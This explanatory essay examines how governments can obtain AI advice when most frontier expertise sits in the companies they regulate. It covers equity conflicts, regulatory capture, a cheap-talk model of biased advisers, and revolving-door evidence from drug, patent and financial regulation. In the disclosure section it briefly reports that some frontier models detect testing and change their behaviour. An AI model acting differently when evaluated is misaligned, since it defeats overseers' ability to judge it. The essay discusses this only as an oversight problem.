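# How governments can get advice on AI when most of the experts work for the companies they regulate

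## Why governments depend on people who work for AI companies

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence need advice from people who understand it. Most of the people who understand the most capable general-purpose models work for frontier developers, the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many also own part of their employer. Regulators of banks and medicines have long had to learn from the firms they regulate, but this dependence is especially strong in AI because the knowledge is new, much of it is unpublished and few organisations have it.

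A decision from June 2026 gives an idea of what officials need to know. That month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT 5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), which cites The Information. The Commerce Department had already used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Regulators thought GPT 5.6 was about as capable as those models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6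 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected that keeping the model from people who defend computer networks would leave infrastructure more exposed.

So a mistake in either direction had a cost. To decide well, an official would have needed answers to questions like these:

- What can this model do, for example in breaking into computer systems, that models already on sale cannot?
- Did the testers get the best performance out of it? A low score can mean a weak model or a weak test.
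- Would the safeguards hold against someone who spent weeks trying to get round them?
- How much do defenders lose by waiting, and how soon will a competitor release something similar?
- What does the company know that it has not written down for the government, such as odd results, doubts among its own staff, or a stronger model already in training?

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these the US government asks. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

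### Three kinds of knowledge

Some of the knowledge the official needs is general AI science, such as how neural networks learn, what published experiments have found, and which standard tests are useful. Professors, doctoral students, nonprofit researchers and company staff all have this knowledge. A government can get it by hiring graduates and reading papers.

The question about weak tests instead requires practical skill in building and testing frontier models. A person with this skill knows how to get a model to do its best on a task and when a surprising score is probably due to a bug. People mostly learn this by doing the work, which happens mostly inside companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, academia produced one, and companies and universities produced five together.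 Researchers at Epoch AI pick the list by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art performance and citations, so it is not a complete count, but the gap between industry and academia is large enough that moderate changes to the list would not close it.

Company employees also have inside knowledge, meaning what they know about their employer's unreleased models, methods, test results and plans because they work there. This knowledge doesn't carry over to other companies, so an Anthropic engineer has the practical skill to ask good questions about GPT 5.6 but no inside knowledge of it. Outsiders also have less public information than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems.

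Compulsory disclosure might solve this for simpler AI systems, but it would not be enough for some frontier models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, beginning with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access, so the court lacks only inside knowledge. The comparison ends with frontier models, some of which can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An official could have every document about such a model and still need someone with practical skill to judge whether the test results are meaningful. Rost rated the six arrangements without other raters and offers the overall pattern as a hypothesis, but the contrast between COMPAS and frontier models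 does not depend on the ratings.

### Discussing a field and contributing to it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have terms for the difference between a well-briefed official and an engineer. The engineer has contributory expertise, which American Scientist (2008), reviewing their book *Rethinking Expertise*, defines as enough skill and tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't fully write down) "to participate fully in an activity". The official may have interactional expertise, which is command of a field's language without the ability to do its work.

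Collins arrived at the idea through his own fieldwork. He was not a physicist, but from the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By 2000 he could hold a heated technical argument with the director of LIGO, the American detector project, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build the four-kilometre machines. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that this sort of understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They also make the bolder conjecture that nobody could tell a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner in a test using language alone. They did not really believe it, and ran such tests with blind people to find where it failed. They were surprised to find no such point, though they concede that the conjecture is very hard to prove or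 disprove.

If Collins and Evans are right, a regulator does not need to have trained a frontier model to judge one. But interactional expertise takes more than reading. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes their scale, which places serious journalism and popular books low, original research papers higher, and what people absorb from a community of researchers above those. Interactional expertise comes from long conversation with that community, and Collins and Evans suggest that it withers or becomes distorted once the conversation stops, though they say this still needs testing. For AI, it would mean that an official who has learned to talk competently about frontier models has to keep talking to the people who build them, most of whom are company staff.

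Contributory expertise is even harder for a regulator to get, because researchers acquire it through a kind of apprenticeship, and for frontier models those apprenticeships are in companies. Testing is a partial exception, because a government can run its own tests. Staff who do that for a few years gain contributory expertise in testing, even if they never train a large model.

Several governments have set up bodies to test or oversee AI models. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and researches their risks, has about eight times that budget. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

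Even a good testing body needs companies to give it access to their models. CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, tests models before release under agreements with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form.

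### Where the experts work and what they earn

New doctorates are the easiest thing to count. Of the people who finished AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 and went into one of three sectors, 288 joined industry, 145 joined academia and nine joined government, going by the survey data in Stanford HAI's chapter on education. That is 65% for industry and 2% for government. (Industry's share drops to about 63% if one includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.)

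Industry's share of new AI PhDs has fallen from 77% in 2022, because the number it hires each year has barely changed while academia's intake has nearly doubled from 79. General AI science seems fairly healthy outside the companies. But universities hired almost a third of the new PhDs and produced only one of 95 notable models, which suggests that a supply of clever graduates is not enough to create practical skill at the frontier. The figures also cover only first jobs, so they leave out professors who later move to companies.

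There is no proper count of experienced people. The best available attempt for the United States is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report on emergency hiring from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Its researchers interviewed current and former US officials, consulted experts outside government and searched public information. They looked for "AI security talent", meaning people with the technical expertise to identify, reduce and respond to AI risks that threaten national security. The table gives their findings by sector.

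| Where they work | What the Institute for Law & AI found | Obstacles to government use |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The highest concentration and nearly the full range of skills; frontier developers alone employ hundreds of safety and security researchers | Equity, pay, availability, foreign citizenship |
| Universities | Deep theory; many doctoral students and postdocs with no company equity | Scattered across many institutions; little experience of urgent operational work; many foreign nationals |
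| FFRDCs (privately run research centres that work for government) | Many US citizens who already have security clearances; existing contracts | Too few people to meet the need alone |
| Nonprofit research groups | Specialised skills, including model testing at METR; lower pay expectations | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Narrow specialisms, flexible schedules | Unusual CVs that standard hiring filters may reject |
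| Federal government | Slightly over 20 staff at CAISI; further groups in the national laboratories, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | Small, stretched teams; trouble recruiting and keeping people |

AI companies have hundreds of researchers, compared with slightly over 20 at the main federal testing centre, but these figures are only a rough guide. The Institute for Law & AI calls any such map of outside experts a "best-guess approximation". Companies are reluctant to reveal who works on what, people change jobs often, and the government has no full list of its own cleared AI specialists. The comparison also leaves out secret work at agencies such as the National Security Agency, so it may understate the government's expertise.

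The researchers counted only US citizens, since classified emergency work usually requires a clearance and only citizens can get one. That suits their purpose, but the map probably understates how concentrated expertise is in frontier companies, because many researchers there are foreign nationals, while nonprofits and FFRDCs employ relatively more citizens. The researchers also designed the map for crisis response, to support a case for new hiring powers. Regulators need many of the same skills, but more steadily.

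Pay is one reason most AI experts work for companies rather than the government. Top researchers at frontier developers can earn seven or even eight figures a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while legal limits keep federal employees to six. This compares the highest company pay with the federal cap, and most company staff earn far less than eight figures. The institute's report adds that federal pay for technical specialists also lags well behind at less extreme levels, and that the gap widens with seniority. Its source for this is a page by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells technical staff to the government, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication of scale. The institute also thinks that many researchers want to work on the newest models, which no government has.

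### Equity and vesting

Much of that pay comes as equity, an ownership stake in the company, which takes several forms. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, a restricted stock unit is a promise of shares on a future date, and a profit participation unit is a claim on future profits. Employees normally have to earn equity by staying at the company, on a schedule called vesting.

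People in the industry call share grants that vest over several years "golden handcuffs", because employees who leave early lose the shares that have not vested. Suppose an engineer joins a frontier developer and receives 4,000 shares, worth $500 each, that vest at 1,000 a year. If the engineer resigns after two years to join a regulator, and the share price has not changed, they keep 2,000 shares worth $1 million and lose the other 2,000, worth the same amount. Any cut in salary adds to that loss.

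Suppose a government asks the same engineer, still at the company, whether to hold back the next model for six months. If the delay cut the share price by 10%, the engineer would lose $100,000 on the vested shares and another $100,000 on the shares still to come. Resigning before giving advice would not fully remove the conflict of interest, because the engineer would still have money at stake in the vested shares until selling them.

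Equity can also give experts a reason to favour strictness. An official might consult an Anthropic engineer about OpenAI's GPT 5.6, for example. The engineer holds a stake in a competitor and would stand to gain if the government kept the model off the market. An expert with either incentive might still give honest advice, but the official cannot easily check, because checking would take the knowledge they consulted the expert to get.

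In June 2026 the people who knew most about GPT 5.6 were the OpenAI employees who had built and tested it. Staff at rival developers had the practical skill but no access to the model's internals. Most university researchers had neither, though they were less likely to own shares in any of the companies. The best-informed advisers a government can find are usually the ones with the most at stake financially in its decisions.

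## Conflict of interest, capture and honest error

An official who gets bad advice about an AI model usually can't tell why it was bad. The adviser may own shares in the developer or may have made a mistake, or the agency may have come to see its job the way the companies do. Each cause needs a different remedy. Making the adviser sell the shares will not fix a faulty test, and rerunning the test will not change how the agency sees its job.

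### Five different problems

An adviser has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose by their advice, even if this doesn't change the advice. An official can often establish this from an employment contract, without judging the advice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and heard about one such arrangement, in which technology companies fund posts for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told them that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the funding affects what such staff recommend, or because people who understand the technology are better at spotting unworkable bills, but the staff have a conflict of interest in both cases.

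Experts can make honest errors even when they have no conflict of interest. Suppose a tester at an AI company spends two weeks trying to get a new model to break into a computer network, fails, and tells the government that the model can't do it. A month later, a customer with better tools succeeds. A professor with no shares in the company could have made the same mistake. If several testers work independently, averaging their findings will partly cancel out their errors, but it won't remove a bias they all share.

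A regulator is captured when an industry, through its own efforts, steadily turns regulation toward its interests and away from the public's. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Mistral, a French AI startup. Cédric O, a co-founder who had been a senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This was at least an attempt to bend regulation, but an attempt alone does not amount to capture.

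Information capture is influence gained by controlling the technical information a regulator relies on, or by flooding the regulator with it. In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described how well-resourced companies send an agency so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. Companies can also gain influence by withholding information. One interviewee cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when developers normally released such details.

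James Kwak, a legal scholar, uses the term "cultural capture" for what happens when regulators come to share an industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. The regulators may not notice it happening. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that some elected officials echo technology executives because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". If Collins and Evans are right that officials can learn to judge a field by talking at length with its practitioners, AI regulators will have to spend a lot of time with company engineers to become competent, and may pick up the engineers' assumptions along with their knowledge.

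### What it takes to prove capture

Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists diagnose it far too readily, often on no better evidence than that a company benefited from a rule. They would require anyone who claims capture to do all of the following:

- Say what the public interest required, in a form that other people could show to be wrong.
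- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The lobbying for Mistral is evidence that people tried to shape the AI Act in the company's favor. To call the Act captured, a critic would still have to say what rules the public needed for companies like Mistral, show that the final law fell short of them, and connect the shortfall to the lobbying.

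This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. One of their examples shows why they want it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator in the United States. Olney expected the commission to become friendlier to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it is only a prediction by an interested observer. Carpenter and Moss think proof of the industry's role is elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator that probably comes closest to meeting the standard.

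For AI, saying what the public interest requires may be the hardest part. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims that Congress has written into law. That is little help where the rules are voluntary, as with the White House's testing framework for frontier models. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy, competitiveness and preventing harm. A light rule may therefore look like good policy to somebody who cares most about innovation and like capture to somebody who cares most about preventing harm.

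Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. They also describe corrosive capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. Earlier scholars worried mostly about the opposite problem, in which established companies use strict rules to keep out competitors.

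These distinctions affect what to do about the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, partly because large technology companies are likely to shape any special rules. If the likely result is weak capture, this part of the argument fails, since a somewhat compromised rule can still be better than none. If the likely result is corrosive capture, having no special rules might be what the companies wanted. Dickinson's other main argument, that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need, does not depend on capture.

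### Dependence without capture

A regulator can come to depend on an industry even if nobody tries to capture it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty models this in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In his model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The field is so complex that the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's attempts to regulate itself. The agency therefore depends heavily on the firm's willingness to make those attempts.

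AI is somewhat similar. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own conduct, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Experts told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. An official who wants to know what a reasonable safety test looks like will naturally start with the tests companies already run.

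McCarty's assumption is too strong for some AI questions. Bodies such as CAISI and AISI can test a model themselves once they have access to it, and they can also draw on published research. The assumption fits much better for a model still in training, where almost everything an official could learn has to come from the developer. This dependence isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires intent, and punishing misconduct would not remove it.

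### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

Officials who have to rely on people with a stake in the outcome need to know how far to trust the advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard economic model of this problem.

In the simplest version of the model, the right policy is a number from 0 to 1, and every number is equally likely. For a decision about releasing an AI model, 0 might mean keeping it off the market and 1 might mean releasing it without restrictions. The adviser knows the right number and the official does not. The official wants the policy to match that number, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, b. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they want. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the official can't check it but knows b.

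If b = 0.05 and the right policy is 0.40, the adviser wants 0.45. If the official believed whatever number the adviser gave, the adviser would say 0.45. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would say 0.50. The official would then subtract more, and the adviser would raise the number again, so no precise number is credible.

Vaguer advice can be credible, but at best the adviser can report which of three ranges contains the right policy: 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, or 0.467 to 1. The official then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. Suppose the right policy is 0.40 and the adviser wants 0.45. An honest report leads to a policy of 0.300, which is 0.15 below what the adviser wants, while exaggerating leads to 0.733, which is 0.283 above it. The adviser therefore does better by reporting honestly.

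Each boundary must be where the adviser is indifferent between the reports on either side. At 0.467, the adviser wants 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. This makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. Claims that the policy should be high are therefore the vaguest, as one would expect, since this adviser is tempted to make them anyway. A fourth range would not fit, because four ranges that grow by 0.2 each time would be longer than the whole scale.

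With no advice, the official's best choice is 0.5, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With three ranges, each contributes the cube of its width divided by 12, and the total is about 0.016. So the advice removes about four fifths of the expected error, even though the adviser is biased and both sides know it. The same calculation for other values of b gives this:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most ranges the adviser can credibly report | Official's expected squared error | Error if the adviser simply decides |
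|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

When the adviser's bias is 0.25 or more, nothing the adviser says is credible. Below that, moderately biased advice can still be valuable, and reducing the bias makes it more informative. A government that refused all advice from people with a conflict of interest would lose useful information.

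The last column shows that with a bias of 0.05, the official loses less by letting the adviser decide than by listening and then deciding, because most of the loss from the second approach comes from information that the adviser can't credibly convey. This supports letting companies regulate themselves only if the official knows that the bias is small. Once the bias passes about 0.29, letting the adviser decide is worse than deciding with no advice, and a company's preferred release policy could easily be that far from the public's.

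The adviser also loses from not being believed. With a bias of 0.05, an adviser's expected loss would be 0.0025 if it could guarantee that it was reporting the exact number, compared with 0.018 if it can only say which of three ranges the number falls in. An AI company whose interests are fairly close to the public's therefore has a selfish reason to let the government check its claims.

### Where the model fits badly

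The assumption that the official knows b is probably the weakest. Financial disclosure would show that an engineer owns $1 million of shares, but not how much the shares influence the engineer. It also wouldn't show any loyalty to colleagues or belief that fast progress saves lives. An official who guesses b wrong will discount the advice by too much or too little.

Lying also usually has some downside for the adviser. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which the adviser can withhold information but can't lie. These models are more realistic when a government testing body can rerun a company's test. The official can then assume the worst about any result the company withholds, which gives the company a reason to share it. This only works if the official knows what to ask for. A company can withhold an odd result from an internal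 experiment without arousing suspicion if nobody outside knows the experiment took place.

The model assumes that the adviser has perfect knowledge without having to work for it. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) instead assumes that acquiring information takes effort, and that less detailed information takes less. The adviser then passes on everything they learn, since there is no point in working to learn something they intend to hide. This is encouraging for a government that commissions a new study from an outside researcher, but it offers little reassurance about advice from company engineers, who learned most of what they know in order to build the product.

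The model also assumes that the expert has perfect knowledge, which rules out honest error. The figures in the table are therefore too optimistic for AI, where even the developers are often unsure what a new system can do. On the other hand, the model treats policy as a single number, while real decisions have several parts. An engineer who is badly biased about whether to delay a release may have no stake in which of two hacking tests is more reliable, so an official can trust the engineer's advice about the tests much more than advice about the delay.

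### What a second adviser adds

Whether it helps to ask a second expert depends on which way that expert is biased. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends the model to two perfectly informed advisers who speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the official does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. With a further round for rebuttal, the official may learn the whole truth.

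A panel of five AI companies that all want lighter rules may protect a government against bias little better than its least biased member would alone, though it could still catch honest errors. The government would do better to add somebody who leans toward caution, such as a researcher at a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules.

The second adviser must also know the facts, which is difficult in frontier AI. In a decision about GPT 5.6, OpenAI's rivals could not have contradicted a false claim about an unpublished test, because they had no inside knowledge of the model, even though they and OpenAI look like an ideal pair of advisers. Opposing biases would not help much unless the government gave the second adviser access to the model or the test results.

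### How far companies have captured AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about AI policy in January and February 2024, when none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

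Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is called corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One think-tank executive thought that developers did not yet have this aim because they had not managed to commercialise their products, which they have since done.

Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. It came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence through academia in 10, and managing information, usually by withholding it, in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned the status of technology executives and experts, but none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak thinks bank regulators had identified with finance. Only one mentioned flooding officials with information. These counts show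 what a small, non-random group thought important after the interviewer had shown them a list of possible channels. They don't measure how much any channel changed policy.

A more recent catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture from news articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can document what companies did to gain influence, but showing that policy changed as a result would take different evidence.

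There is now some direct evidence on one channel, public comments to agencies. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. After removing very short comments and near-duplicates, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments from 40 AI dockets. A docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The paper used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against hand-labelled comments, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

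Business comments contained few citations, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments from universities and civil society groups cited 2.4 and 2.3 times as many, respectively. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

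This is decent evidence against the flooding kind of information capture, at least through public comments. But trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may arrive through them. The business category also includes companies other than frontier developers. The comparison holds length constant, so it leaves out any advantage companies get from writing more, and citation counts don't measure quality. Fewer citations don't necessarily mean less influence, either. Tran and colleagues note earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules, and they could not measure the effect of the AI comments.

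We can learn very little about private advice from these findings. It is hard to mislead an agency in public comments, because critics can read them and reply, and officials can look up the sources. In a closed meeting, no critic can reply to a company engineer, who may be describing test results that no outsider has seen. This is close to the situation in Crawford and Sobel's model. A developer could file a short public comment with four citations and still be the government's only source on what its next model can do. Companies also dominate the private channels. According to counts cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and took part in 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

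## What company ties did to advice and enforcement in other regulated industries

Governments have relied on experts with company ties in medicine, patents and finance for long enough that researchers can measure some of the effects. The results are mixed, but they suggest which ties and which jobs are most worrying.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. The members are mostly clinicians and biomedical researchers, and some consult for drug companies or own shares in them. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with their declared financial interests.

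Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor that members with no ties had. If 60% of members without ties backed a drug, about 69% of members with ties only to the sponsor would back it. The researcher, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has put the gap at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had nearly five times the odds of members without ties, so about 88% of them would back the same drug.

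The votes of members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not detectably different from those of members with no ties. Their interests may have roughly cancelled out, or doctors whom several companies consult may be leading experts who depend on none of them.

These correlations don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may choose advisers who already think well of its drug. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes that ties to industry may also go with expertise. A member with ties might therefore vote for a drug because they understand it better. Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. Pham-Kanter attributes the difference in findings to having much more data, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

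A biased vote also doesn't necessarily change the result. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes research arguing that conflicts had little practical effect on committees' decisions. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's finding if most votes are lopsided. But at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026), and members influence each other in discussion before they vote.

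Kanter and Mankowitz also looked at indirect ties through advocacy groups, a kind of tie that the FDA has mostly neglected. Committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves but often help run groups that do. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11% of the meetings, the group had money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes.

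### Studies that companies pay for

Committees can judge only the evidence they are given, and companies pay for much of it. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

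Sloppy methods do not seem to be the reason. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the standard checks can't detect. A company could, for instance, run a flawless trial that compares its product with a weak rival treatment.

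Companies may also choose to fund trials of products that are more likely to work, so part of the gap may not be bias. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Their figures for harms are too imprecise to be very useful.

*Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Guidelines, Advisory Committee Reports, Opinion Pieces, and Narrative Reviews* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) examined expert advice on drugs and devices. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device as documents whose authors had none (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between the documents could explain some of this.

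### Officials with an eye on their next job

An official may have no current tie to an industry and still hope to work in it later. Economists have two rival hypotheses about what this does. On one, officials go easy on the companies that might hire them. On the other, they work harder, because employers will pay for skill and a tough record shows it. The hypotheses predict different things in each of the three jobs that researchers have studied most closely:

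| Officials | If they go easy on future employers | If they work harder to show their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | They grant more patents to the firms that later hire them | They treat those firms like any others |
| Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator | Those who leave for law firms get weaker penalties | Those who leave get stronger penalties |
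| Bank regulators | Fewer move to the private sector when enforcement is heavy | More move when enforcement is heavy |

US patent examiners seem to go easier on firms that later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers, nearly all of which are law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6% to 17.6%) more likely to grant applications from firms that later hired them. The patents they granted to these firms later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse.

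The design is unusually good. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical area, so examiners can't pick a favourite firm's easy cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, so examiners who are lenient to everybody don't distort the result.

Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt that examiners simply granted a firm's strong applications on merit and then decided to apply for a job there. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring a lot of examiners. It also extended to other firms with offices in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Examiners who later left the patent office were more lenient toward firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed were not.

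The main estimate probably depends on few decisions, though. Judging by the paper's sample sizes, only about 170 of the million applications came from a firm that later hired the examiner. The result for neighbouring firms excludes those applications and is in the same direction, so it is valuable support for the main estimate.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. The 31% who later joined private law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but they were no more or less likely to have charged the chief executive or referred the case for criminal prosecution.

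The pattern was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues measured this by counting the cases in their sample that each firm had defended. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers at the 75th percentile of this count than for those at the median. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. One would expect weaker enforcement if the lawyers had been trying to win favour with the firms.

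Better lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, but these are crude measures of ability. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, and the easiest way to favour a company may be not to file a case at all. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study casts doubt revolving door hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. Even within the sample there were some signs of leniency, with weaker enforcement on some measures when lawyers bound for the specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

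deHaan and colleagues also looked at movement in the other direction, which matters for any government thinking of hiring from industry. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got much the same results as everyone else.

The evidence on bank regulators is broader but cruder. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 34,000 online CVs to trace people who had worked for US bank regulators over 25 years. More regulators left for the private sector in the states and years with the most severe enforcement, and more people joined the regulators too. This fits the idea that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, and counts against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. But the data don't show how any individual regulator treated any bank, and Lucca and colleagues call the evidence somewhat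 naive. They add that regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules complicated.

### Why the answer may depend on the job

The SEC and patent studies conflict less than they seem. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough lawyers were in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated particular firms. An official could work hard in most cases and still favour one prospective employer. Something like this may happen at credit rating agencies, where analysts sometimes join companies whose debt they have rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies in which such analysts gave their future employers modestly higher ratings, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In one study, the analysts who moved were also more accurate overall.

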